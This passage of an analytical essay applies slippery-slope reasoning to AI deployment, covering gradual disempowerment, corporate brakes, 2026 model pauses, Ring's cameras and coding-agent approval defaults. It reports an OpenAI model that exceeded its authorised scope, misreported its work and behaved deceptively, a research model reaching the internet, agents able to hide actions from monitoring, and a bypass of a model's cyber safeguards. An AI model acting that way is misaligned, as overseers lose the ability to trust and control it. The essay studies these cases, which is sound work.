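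Limiting companies' political influence can itself start a slippery slope. Massachusetts once banned companies from campaigning on certain ballot measures. Volokh thinks the state was probably trying to make it easier to impose new burdens on them, such as a corporate income tax. The Supreme Court struck down the ban.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this feedback to society as a whole. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people's work. Workers can strike, and consumers can spend their wages elsewhere. For over a century, about 60% of America's economic output has gone to labour.

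If AI did most of the work, people would lose much of their income, along with the power to strike or boycott. Governments funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to keep citizens satisfied. Companies would use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would make them wealthier still. Kulveit and colleagues think that humanity could permanently lose control of its future this way, even if no AI system tried to seize power.

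In the handgun example, the owners' opinions stay the same but their numbers fall, whereas AI could reduce people's economic weight without changing their opinions or their numbers. But because votes don't depend on wages, a jobless majority could still tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues accept that such payments might keep people well off, but argue that people would have less and less say over what the economy produced. They also fear that governments would use AI to influence citizens, who would then find it harder to organise. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether voters act while they still have economic power.

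Wealth can buy influence, and influence can bring more wealth, without the process running out of control. Whether it does also depends on how strong the feedback is. Suppose lobbying wins a company a law worth $1 billion, and the company uses the money to win a second law worth $500 million, then a third worth $250 million, and so on. Its total gains will approach $2 billion but never exceed it. If each law is instead worth as much as the last, its total gains have no limit.

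Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies with strict human oversight to lose to those without it. This is true only if oversight costs a company more than it saves. Suppose oversight costs $5 million a year and prevents an accident that would cost the company $20 million. If the accident would otherwise have a 30% chance each year, oversight saves $6 million a year on average and is worth keeping. If better AI reduces the chance to 10%, oversight saves only $2 million, and competition will favour companies that drop it. They may then drop it even if the accident would harm outsiders far more than the company.

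Labour's share of the economy stayed stable through many earlier waves of automation, which is some evidence against the forecast. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to move to others, whereas AI may be able to do the new tasks as well. If they are right, the past is a poor guide, but they would still have to show that governments couldn't or wouldn't respond. The American government's power to make Anthropic disable two of its models suggests that states can still overrule a very large AI company, though not that they will do so for the people with the least economic power.

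## What stops or reverses a step in a legislature and in a company

The order that made Anthropic disable two models was an emergency measure. A legislature moving from A to B also faces permanent obstacles. A bill may have to pass two chambers and get an executive's signature, and some changes need a supermajority. Courts can strike down a law that violates a constitutional right, and the judges have to explain their decision.

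### Why a limit on B makes A safer

Making every change harder to pass doesn't protect the middle position, which in Volokh's camera example is limited cameras (A). A has 56% support, and full surveillance (B) has 60% once the cameras are up, so no single threshold allows A and stops B. A 55% threshold lets both pass. A 58% threshold blocks A, and therefore B, but then the majority doesn't get the limited cameras it wanted.

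A constitutional right that forbids only the later step, B, can stop a legislature from moving from A to B. Volokh argues that such rights can make regulation easier to pass. If people had a right to own guns that still allowed registration, gun owners could accept a register with less fear that it would lead to confiscation.

The 14% of voters who want limited cameras and nothing more are in a similar position. Suppose each of them values limited cameras at 10 and full surveillance at −40, compared with no cameras. They gain from A only if its chance of leading to B is below 20%. If they are sure that B will follow, they vote against A, which then gets 42% and fails. If a constitutional right cuts the chance of B to 10%, A is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 to them, and they can support it.

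These voters have to trust the courts, and the right must not be so broad that it forbids A too. A right to equal treatment can instead lead from A to B, if a court decides that A without B is discrimination. Volokh notes that courts prevent this kind of slope when they defer to the distinctions a legislature draws.

Few of these obstacles have a direct equivalent in a company, where one executive can often approve both A and B. Volokh suggests coupling A with assurances that B will not follow, and a chief executive could likewise promise the head of safety that a trial won't lead to a general release. But the chief executive can break that promise, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause.

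### Brakes that companies do have

When customers use a model on a company's servers, the company can withdraw it from everyone at once. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the order on its two models, according to The Geek's *Claude Fable 5 возвращается*. A legislature can rarely repeal a law that quickly. But a company can restore a model as easily as it withdrew it.

A company can also release a product in stages and stop after any of them. It may also hold back because it could be liable for the harm. Suppose B would earn $300 million but has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of harm. The expected harm is $500 million, so a company that had to pay for all of it would not launch B. But a company worth $10 billion can't lose more than $10 billion, so its expected loss is only $100 million and it would launch B. Liability is therefore a weak deterrent when the potential harm far exceeds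 what the company is worth.

Insurance could fill this gap. An insurer that covered the other $40 billion would charge at least $400 million, which would make B unprofitable. The insurer might also offer a discount to a company that kept human approval. But the company has little reason to buy this cover unless a law or a customer requires it, and insurers may refuse to sell it. Anthropic's prospectus warned of a catastrophic incident that might be uninsurable, according to the International Business Times.

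A contract can work a little like a constitutional limit. Suppose a company sells hospitals an agent that asks for approval, and promises to pay them $30 million if it ever removes the approval step. If removing the step would earn only $20 million, the company keeps it, so a cautious head of safety can support selling the agent. But if the hospitals later want the step removed, they can waive the penalty. To prevent this, the company would have to owe the money to someone who will still oppose the removal, such as a patients' group.

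### Steps that are hard to take back

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. If a company publishes the weights, it can later stop offering the model but can't delete other people's copies.

Publishing the weights also gives other people control over access and autonomy. A company may advise users to approve each action of an agent built on its model, but a programmer who has the weights can build one that acts without approval. In Volokh's terms, others can take step B, and the company can't stop them by changing its mind. Publication therefore can't be a trial, because a trial is useful only if the company can stop after a bad result.

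Even a hosted model becomes harder to withdraw as customers come to depend on it. Suppose a company learns that keeping an agent on sale will cost it $30 million in lawsuits. If it learns this in the first week, withdrawing the agent would cost only $2 million in refunds, so the company withdraws it. If it finds out two years later, the harm is the same, but customers have reorganised their work around the agent. Withdrawing it would then cost $50 million in broken contracts, so the company keeps selling it.

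### Four steps that companies took back

In the summer and autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI stopped several things they had started or planned.

| What stopped | Main reason given | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, on 12 June | A government order, after researchers found a way round its cyber safeguards | It returned on 1 July with an extra filter |
| OpenAI's largest planned training run, in August | The need for stronger security for models with possible Critical cyber capabilities | It restarted on 28 August |
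| Training of OpenAI's most capable models, in September | A research model had gained access to the internet | It resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked |
| The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September | The model exceeded its authorised scope and did not describe its work well enough | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

Anthropic had launched Fable 5 three days before the government's order. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026), Amazon researchers had reported a way to make the model find certain software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. The order barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched the model off for everyone.

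Anthropic complied but objected. It argued that a narrow technique did not justify recalling the model, and that applying the same standard to every company "would essentially halt all new model deployments", according to Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?* (2026). It also said that other companies' models could find the same flaws. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep those flaws from attackers.

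Anthropic added a filter that it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of tests, and sent the blocked requests to an older model. It left the underlying model unchanged. The Geek cited a *Politico* report that the government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look harder for risks, cooperate on future releases and report malicious activity.

Customers may also have got a weaker product. The testing group BridgeMind said Fable 5's bug-fixing score fell from 86.2 to 25.9 because the filter sent too many tasks to the older model (IBTimes UK, *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'*), but nobody has independently verified that result. Mythos 5, a less restricted version of the same technology, returned only to vetted American organisations, though Anthropic had also limited access to it before the order (Schenck, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's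 no fairy tale*).

OpenAI's September pause in AI training lasted 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). During the pause, the AI agents that test OpenAI's barriers found several previously unknown flaws, and the company fixed them before it resumed training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

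OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra looked more final. The company had planned to release the model in October. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, OpenAI found that the model didn't accurately disclose what it had done in some tests and showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. OpenAI gave no new release date (Mediafax, *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*), and Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, called the decision a cancellation.

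About seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI rated it Critical in cybersecurity. It was also OpenAI's first public model rated High for speeding up AI development, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters. Neither outlet reported how the new model did on the tests that had held back GPT-6.1.

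OpenAI therefore gave up one model, but customers got a better Astra about two and a half to seven weeks late, depending on when in the planned month it would have been released. The other three cases were also delays. Anthropic and OpenAI each resumed what they had stopped, with stricter safeguards.

How reassuring this is depends on which B someone fears. OpenAI has moved away from training powerful models with access to the internet, at least for now, but the pauses only postponed the public release of ever more capable models. These four cases can't show how often companies give up a step for good, because a company may drop a project it never announced.

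### Ways to hold a line

Rizzo and Whitman list seven ways of coping with slippery slopes in law, ethics and public policy. Each could have a counterpart in a company.

| Method | Legal or ethical example | Possible version for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the trade-off | Weigh A's benefits against the harm of B | Count the risk of unattended use as a cost of the trial |
| Draw an arbitrary line | Do not execute a murderer with an IQ of 70 or below | Let the agent run for no more than four hours |
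| Appeal to a rule's purpose | Allow toy cars in a park that bans vehicles to protect pedestrians | Ask whether a person could still stop the agent in time |
| Draw a line with a reason behind it | Ban abortion once a fetus has a functioning cerebral cortex | Require approval for actions that nobody can undo |
| Limit precedent | Treat an exception as a one-off | Do not let approval of a coding agent count for an email agent |
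| Set a presumption | Treat people under 18 as minors unless a court decides otherwise | Forbid unattended use unless the product team shows it is safe |
| Require a supermajority or constitutional change | Put the voting age in the constitution | Require the board and a separate trust to agree |

Rizzo and Whitman think these methods can slow a slide, but none is foolproof, because a product manager who can't evade a four-hour limit can still ask why it isn't five hours. An appeal to the rule's purpose may settle the question if everyone agrees on that purpose. If they don't, the argument just moves to the purpose, which is vaguer than the limit.

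Changing the American voting age takes a constitutional amendment, but in a company, the people who grant exceptions often write the rules as well. Judges can also do both, which is one reason Rizzo and Whitman think slippery slopes are hard to stop in law.

A presumption may suit a company better than an absolute rule. Suppose an agent may run for only four hours unless its team can show that eight is safe. A team with strong evidence gets its eight hours, so it has less reason to oppose the limit itself. If the evidence is ambiguous, the agent stays at four. But if every team can cite the last exception, the presumption may speed up the slide toward longer runs.

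Refusals can set precedents too. A safety reviewer at OpenAI could now argue that because the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra for exceeding its authorised scope, it should hold back any later model with the same fault. A company that wants its refusals to serve as precedents should record its reasons for them as carefully as its reasons for approving a release.

### What might bind a company

A company's charter can act as a constitution if it forbids a specific step and is hard to change. A promise to benefit humanity is too vague for this, because a product manager and a head of safety could both sincerely claim that it supports them. Rizzo and Whitman similarly criticize using "social value" to decide which speech deserves protection, because judges have very different ideas of what is valuable.

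Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a more concrete safeguard, but its power is mainly to choose directors, and it doesn't approve most launches. It would protect A better if the company's charter required the trustees' consent to a particular B and made that requirement hard to remove.

Outside evaluators can find problems that a company has missed. In a pilot review in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, according to The Straits Times. Agents could have used one weakness to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this. Evaluators can publish reasons and evidence, as a court can, but they can't overturn a company's decision to release a system, so someone with power over the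 company has to act on their findings.

The White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so a company that breaks it mainly risks criticism. New requirements in California and the European Union make it harder for a company to change its safety rules quietly. OpenAI, for example, explains important changes to the framework it wrote to meet those requirements. This partly resembles a judge's duty to give reasons, but the company can still make the change. A law that forbade a particular later step (Volokh's B) would be much closer to the constitutional limit he describes, and it would bind the company's rivals too.

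### Slow adoption as a brake

A company can release B long before many people use it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread slowly where mistakes have serious consequences, and that its largest effects on society will take decades. They compare AI to electricity, which took nearly 40 years to have a clear effect on productivity because factories had to change their layouts and reorganise work.

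"Against Predictive Optimization" covers about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour or outcomes, such as whether someone will commit a crime. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. Newer methods are harder to test. For example, the software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which often meant the doctor had already spotted the problem.

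Regulators slow deployment further. Narayanan and Kapoor cite American supervision of medical devices and the European Union's strict requirements for high-risk AI. If a company offered hospitals an agent that prescribed drugs without a doctor's signature, regulators and cautious hospitals could keep B rare for years. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, partly because safety concerns limited how quickly companies could expand testing.

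Adoption can be slow even where mistakes do little harm. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Those figures are two years old, and they measure how much people used AI, which is weak evidence of how much they let it do unsupervised.

Customers' decisions about whether to adopt a product probably slow the spread of access more than they slow increases in autonomy. A hospital that has never used an agent has to choose one, test it and train its staff. A programmer who already uses one may get a more autonomous version when the company changes a default setting, as Anthropic did with Claude Code. Some customers will switch the setting back, but B no longer depends on each customer deciding to adopt it.

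*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI spreads slowly in dangerous settings but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor understate how much it could change human life. AI could spread slowly at first and still have a large effect later.

People who make slippery slope arguments may also disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about when to act. According to a review on the legal website Jotwell, Narayanan and Kapoor think new laws against catastrophic harm from advanced AI would be premature, because such laws would probably aim at the wrong problems. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they recommend resilience, which means being ready to respond to unforeseeable effects. People who make slippery slope arguments instead propose giving up or restricting A because they predict it will lead to B.

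Responding after a problem appears can work well. Automated trading probably contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices. The crash led to new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. This approach could also work for a hosted agent if the company can still afford to withdraw it. It is much less suited to published weights, so someone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about prediction could still have good reason to worry about B before a company publishes a model's weights.

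## Two sequences traced: home cameras and coding agents

In 1993, the vice-chairwoman of the health commission in Princeton, New Jersey, denied that there was a slippery slope toward a total ban on smoking in public places. She said the commission mainly wanted to keep minors away from cigarette machines. In 2000, the commission banned smoking in restaurants, taverns and other public places. Volokh puts newspaper reports of the two events side by side in his conclusion. Attitudes to smoking may have hardened enough in those seven years to produce the ban anyway, so the sequence alone doesn't prove slippage.

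Volokh admits that it is often hard to tell whether A caused B or whether B would have happened even if someone had blocked A. People may wrongly conclude that A caused B, or they may wrongly dismiss A's role, because once B exists they tend to assume that powerful forces made it inevitable. Both mistakes are tempting with home security cameras and coding agents, which have gone well beyond their first versions.

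### What would count as evidence

Suppose 100 companies take step A, and 80 of them go on to B. Another 100 companies, otherwise just like them, never take A, and 60 of them do B anyway. Taking A raises the chance of B from 60% to 80%, so there is a slippery slope from A to B. But if A never prevents B, only about 20 of the 80 companies did B because of A, which is a 25% chance for any one of them.

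Nobody can find 200 matching companies, so anyone studying a real sequence has to rely on weaker evidence.

| Evidence | Suggests that A led to B | Suggests that B would have come anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Internal plans | Managers meant to stop at A and changed their minds because of it | Managers planned B before they did A |
| Timing | B follows something A produced, such as customers or data | B follows a new technology, or came before A |
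| Companies that skipped A | They don't do B | They go straight to B |
| Places where the law blocks B | People who have A press for the law to change | People want B just as much without A |

Volokh cites a 1976 *New Yorker* article in which a gun-control advocate proposed first slowing handgun sales, then registering handguns, then banning almost everyone from owning one. The advocate clearly wanted B, the ban, but still had to persuade legislators who might not want it. A chief executive with a similar plan may not need to persuade anyone. An early plan for B is therefore better evidence in a company than in a legislature that B would have happened anyway, unless A supplied something the plan needed.

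### Ring's cameras

Amazon's Ring began with a doorbell camera and later added face recognition, video search and ways to share footage with the police, according to Biometric Update's *Ring's surveillance network is learning to move as Amazon unveils autonomous cameras*. Owners can now find a recording by describing it in ordinary words. This is a private version of Volokh's street cameras, which start without face recognition and later gain it. But individual households buy Ring's cameras, so no vote decides whether a street has them.

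Ring's Familiar Faces feature recognises regular visitors and sends the owner messages such as "Mom at Front Door". It is off by default and lets an owner name up to 50 people, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit*. Ring deletes an unnamed person's profile after 30 days without another sighting. Volokh mentions camera systems with a stricter rule, "no match, no memory", which immediately discard the image of anyone they aren't looking for. Familiar Faces can't follow that rule because it is supposed to learn new faces.

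The other feature, Search Party, connects the cameras in a neighbourhood to look for lost dogs. 404 Media's *Leaked Email Suggests Ring Plans to Expand Search Party Surveillance Beyond Dogs* reports that Ring launched it in October 2025 and turned it on by default. B could therefore mean face recognition at a single door, which has happened, or a search for people across a neighbourhood, which has not.

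### Did doorbells lead to face recognition?

In October 2026, Apple entered the market with cameras and a video doorbell that can recognise familiar faces, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Face on File* (2026). Apple apparently had little trouble starting with face recognition, which suggests that Ring may not have needed to sell ordinary doorbells for years before offering it. Google's cameras have a similar feature, according to BGR's *This Popular Video Doorbell Feature Is Leading To Lawsuits*.

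Suppose you first think slippage and inevitability are equally likely explanations. You also think a newcomer would include face recognition 20% of the time if ordinary doorbells had to come first, and 60% of the time if better technology and customer demand were enough. Apple's announcement should then lower your estimate for slippage from 50% to 25%. Slippage remains possible because Apple could benefit from the years its rivals had spent getting customers used to cameras on their doors.

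Demand is a plausible explanation because many owners would like to know whether the person outside is a relative or a stranger. The people being filmed have much less say. Amazon says its delivery drivers typically make at least 150 stops a day, according to SmarterArticles. If only 2% of homes used face recognition, a driver making 150 stops would have a 95% chance of meeting at least one such camera that day. Together, the householders' small, separate choices would leave the driver little chance of avoiding the technology.

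Three proposed class actions against Amazon and Google have been filed on behalf of people including delivery workers, neighbours and visitors. Amazon has asked a court to dismiss one of them, arguing that the plaintiffs haven't plausibly alleged that Ring collected their biometric data, as Biometric Update reported. That may be hard for them to show, since a visitor usually can't tell whether the owner has turned the feature on.

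### Did doorbells lead to searches?

Search Party is better evidence of a cost-lowering slope. Suppose a lost dog passes 20 houses, and each participating camera has a 30% chance of spotting it. If one house has a camera, the chance of finding the dog is 30%, but if ten do, it is 97%. A new company with a camera on one house in twenty could hardly offer such a service, but Ring could because it had already sold so many doorbells for another purpose.

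The law professor Peter Swire, whom Volokh cites, described the same effect in government databases. Once somebody has paid for a database, it can be worth using for purposes that would never have justified building it. Social Security numbers came with an assurance that they wouldn't serve as national identity numbers, but once the government had paid to set up the system, it was tempting to use the numbers for many other purposes.

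Ring's founder, Jamie Siminoff, seems to have seen Search Party in this way. In an email to staff in October 2025, he described it as "first for finding dogs" and called it a foundation for Ring's mission. He wrote that one could "now see a future" in which Ring was able to eliminate neighbourhood crime, according to TechRadar's *Ring says its leaked plan to 'zero out crime in neighborhoods'*. The word "now" suggests that building the feature had changed what he thought was possible. Search Party could have supplied the means even if he had wanted to fight crime with cameras for years, as he may have.

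According to Android Authority, Ring replied that Siminoff had been describing the technology's broad potential, and that Search Party was only for lost pets and used no human biometrics. In a letter to Siminoff in February 2026, the American congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi (2026) pointed out that the same cameras also film people, including near hospitals, schools and courthouses. Searching for people might therefore require no new cameras.

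But Ring hasn't done it. In September 2026, Search Party still covered only dogs, according to TechRadar's *Ring is launching its hyper-local Neighbours network in the UK next month*. A camera's owner also decides whether to tell the dog's owner about a sighting. Volokh suggests studying cases where a slippery slope seemed plausible but no slippage occurred, and so far this is one of them. But a year is too short to know whether it will remain one, because Siminoff didn't say when he expected the change.

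### Public attention and state law

Search Party got only some attention when it launched, but drew an extreme backlash after Ring promoted it during the Super Bowl in February 2026, according to 404 Media. The feature had already been running for months. This fits small-change tolerance, since people who would object to a camera network didn't notice it until Ring advertised it.

The backlash may also have stopped a further step. In October 2025, Ring agreed to let police send requests for footage through Flock Safety, best known for its licence plate readers. Ring ended the agreement four months later, soon after the advertisement. It blamed a lack of time and resources, according to Yanko Design's *Ring wants to put a drone in your house* (2026). The timing suggests that public anger mattered, but Ring would have given the same reason if it had simply found the project too expensive. Police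 in the United States can still ask Ring's customers for footage by another route.

There is little sign that living with cameras makes people more willing to accept the next kind. American cities and counties have been cancelling their contracts with Flock, and one anti-surveillance group counted roughly 90 cancellations in August 2026 alone, as Yanko Design reported. This is weak evidence about what most people think, because householders who happily turn on face recognition don't make the news, but it does count against the idea that cameras reliably make people more tolerant of surveillance.

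Ring has also taken a step that may restrict later uses. Wilmot (2026), in *Ring is changing how it protects your security camera footage*, reported that Ring would make a new form of encryption the default for its users worldwide. If the encryption prevents Ring from reading the footage, a search across many homes becomes harder to run.

The clearest barrier is legal. People in Illinois and Texas can buy a Ring doorbell but can't turn on Familiar Faces, according to BGR. So a law can block B while A stays on sale. This doesn't show that doorbells caused face recognition elsewhere, because we don't know what Ring would have done in a state where it had never sold doorbells.

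Ring's neighbourhood message board opened in Britain in October 2026, without the feature that lets police request footage. In *When neighbourhood watch becomes a biometric surveillance network*, the former surveillance camera commissioner Fraser Sampson expects the missing functions to "inevitably arrive". A slippery slope argument against the board works only if those functions can be avoided, because if they are inevitable, the board can affect only when they arrive.

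In November 2026, after launching Search Party and Familiar Faces, Ring announced a drone that flies around the home and a robot that patrols shops and offices. According to Yanko Design, Amazon had already sold a patrolling robot to small businesses in late 2023 and shut down that programme the following year. The idea of a security camera that moves therefore can't have come from Search Party, which launched two years after that robot went on sale.

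None of this shows whether Ring's managers disagreed about these features, so it can't support the model of shifting votes on a committee. There is also no evidence that anyone demanded face recognition on grounds of equal treatment.

### Coding agents and the approval prompt

For coding agents, A is an agent that asks before running a command or changing a file, and B is one that does most of its work without asking. Claude Code's default was originally A. Users accepted 93% of its requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A later figure of 97% may come from a different sample, so the increase doesn't show that users became less careful.

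B was available long before it became the default. Claude Code had a setting that skipped all the prompts. In September 2025, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, offered three levels of control, from explicit approval to full access to the user's files and the internet, according to OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex*. So neither company had to learn from A before offering B. Over the following year, the number of people using B changed, and so did the companies' recommendations.

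| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Anthropic offers auto mode, in which an automated check replaces most approval requests |
| April 2026 | OpenAI offers Auto-review, in which a second agent decides on most requests |
| August 2026 | Anthropic makes auto mode the default for several types of customer |
| October 2026 | Anthropic announces that it will become the default in most Claude apps |

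### Does experience make users less cautious?

The best data on this come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The company measured how often people who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025 let it work without any manual approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%.

Anthropic thinks this reflects steadily growing trust, but adds that some users may have wanted fewer prompts from the start and needed time to change their settings. Growing trust would fit a slope in which using A changes people's attitude to B. Repeated approvals without an accident could also lead to normalisation of deviance, which we can't distinguish from justified trust using these figures.

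Another possibility is that people who require approval are more likely to quit. Suppose 100 people start using Claude Code, of whom 20 always let it work without approval and 80 never do. After 750 sessions, all 20 remain, but only 30 of the 80 do, because the other 50 found the approval prompts tiresome and left. The share of people who let it work without approval has risen from 20% to 40%, although nobody has changed their habits. To rule this out, Anthropic would have to follow the same people over time.

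Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users were still supervising the agent, but in a different way. However, the most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or a correction, and another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. These reasons show that users were paying attention to their work, but it is less clear that they would have noticed a dangerous command.

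### Better models or more trust?

Claude Code's longest turns nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds.

Anthropic argues that better models can't be the whole explanation, because the longest turns grew smoothly rather than jumping with each new release. This is reasonable, but people may take weeks to discover what a new model can do, which would smooth out a jump. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was growing fast. Suppose experienced users have two very long turns in every 1,000 and newcomers have none. If newcomers grow to make up half of all turns, the overall rate falls to one in 1,000 without any experienced user becoming more cautious.

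Results from Anthropic's own staff fit the explanation that the technology improved. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. People have good reason to intervene less when an agent makes fewer mistakes.

Demand alone could also explain this sequence. In a separate study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic reported that the share of GitHub projects with coding agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. The average Claude Code user spent 20 hours a week with it. Someone who uses an agent that much has a strong reason to want fewer interruptions, whether or not they have become more relaxed about the risks.

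An experiment could separate these explanations. Anthropic could randomly assign new users to start with approval prompts or auto mode, and let them all change the setting at any time. If 40% of each group had turned off every check after 500 sessions, starting with prompts would have made no difference. If 40% of those who started with prompts had done so, but only 20% of those who started with auto mode, the prompts would have helped push people toward the riskier setting.

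### How users' habits changed the default

The evidence for small-change tolerance is stronger. Anthropic reports that, by June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing certain commands to run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any program written in a language such as Python. A Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere, so a rule that looks limited permits nearly everything. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. OpenAI also found that a sizable minority of its staff had allowed every command beginning with "python".

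A programmer who removes their own prompts falls outside Volokh's definition, which covers only what other people do later. The definition does cover a later decision by the company. Anthropic cited its users' habits when it changed the default, and the change also applied to users who read every request. Those who had already chosen a setting could keep it, but new sessions started in auto mode for careful users who had relied on the old default, so other people's carelessness with A had helped bring about B for them.

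Whether they are worse off depends on how careful they were. Auto mode stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, so a user who would have caught 95% by reviewing commands themselves loses some protection. But a quarter of interactive sessions were already starting with permission checks bypassed, and a user who moves from that setting to auto mode gains an automated check.

Enforcement-need slopes begin with people ignoring a rule, as these users did. But both companies responded by replacing human approval with an automated check that was harder to ignore and interrupted people less, rather than by making people read the prompts. One of Anthropic's customers, the payroll company Gusto, adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely.

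### OpenAI's version

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative example of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Codex carried out 9,280 of them within a restricted environment and needed permission for the other 720. A reviewing agent approved 713 of those and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of the seven cases and stopped to ask a person in the other three. With manual approval, it would have stopped 720 times, 240 times as often. By the end of April, most of OpenAI's own use of the Codex desktop app, measured by the amount of text processed, was in auto-review mode.

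OpenAI introduced Auto-review about a month after Anthropic introduced auto mode. OpenAI may have been matching its competitor, but a shared problem explains the release just as well. Trębacz and colleagues say constant approval requests drove users to give Codex full access, and Anthropic described a similar problem with approval requests. The short gap suggests that OpenAI was already working on Auto-review when auto mode came out, although Anthropic's experience with Cowork shows that a company can build such products in a couple of weeks.

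Trębacz and colleagues also write that agents like Codex should eventually have the same permissions as employees. They call this the far future, but add in a footnote that it may come as soon as late 2026. Anyone who fears that outcome has good reason to see Auto-review as a step toward it. But because OpenAI already has that goal, reaching it wouldn't by itself prove slippage. Better evidence would be security staff who had opposed giving agents these permissions changing their minds because of Auto-review's record.

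The companies have also tightened some controls. According to *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (Vaughan, 2026), in August OpenAI removed an older option called "full-auto" from the command-line version of Codex and blocked the use of passwords and other credentials in projects the user hadn't marked as trusted. The same update made it easier to hand approval decisions to the reviewing agent.

What users do with A can also affect the law. In February, Anthropic cited its findings about experienced users when it advised policymakers not to require human approval of every action. It argued that such rules would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. That may be right, but Anthropic was using people's behaviour under A to argue against a law that would keep companies at A. If lawmakers accept the argument, they will be treating common practice as a guide to what the rules should be, much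 as Volokh's voters treat an existing law as evidence that it is right.

### A first step that Apple gave up

In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would check photos being uploaded to iCloud against a database of known images of child sexual abuse. Many critics accepted the aim but feared that, once the system existed, a government could order Apple to add other images to the database, such as political posters. This was a cost-lowering argument, since adding images would cost far less than building the system.

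Apple promised to refuse such orders, but it postponed the plan within a month and abandoned it in December 2022. It later gave the risk of a slippery slope as one of its reasons. This resembles Volokh's slippery slope inefficiency, in which people forgo the benefits of A because they fear B. Because Apple never took the first step, nobody can know whether governments would have demanded the second or whether Apple would have kept its promise.

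Apple's critics had an advantage over Ring's. They learned about the system before it was on anyone's phone, so they could oppose A itself. When Search Party provoked a backlash, Ring's cameras were already on people's doors, and the argument was mostly about what else Ring would use them for.
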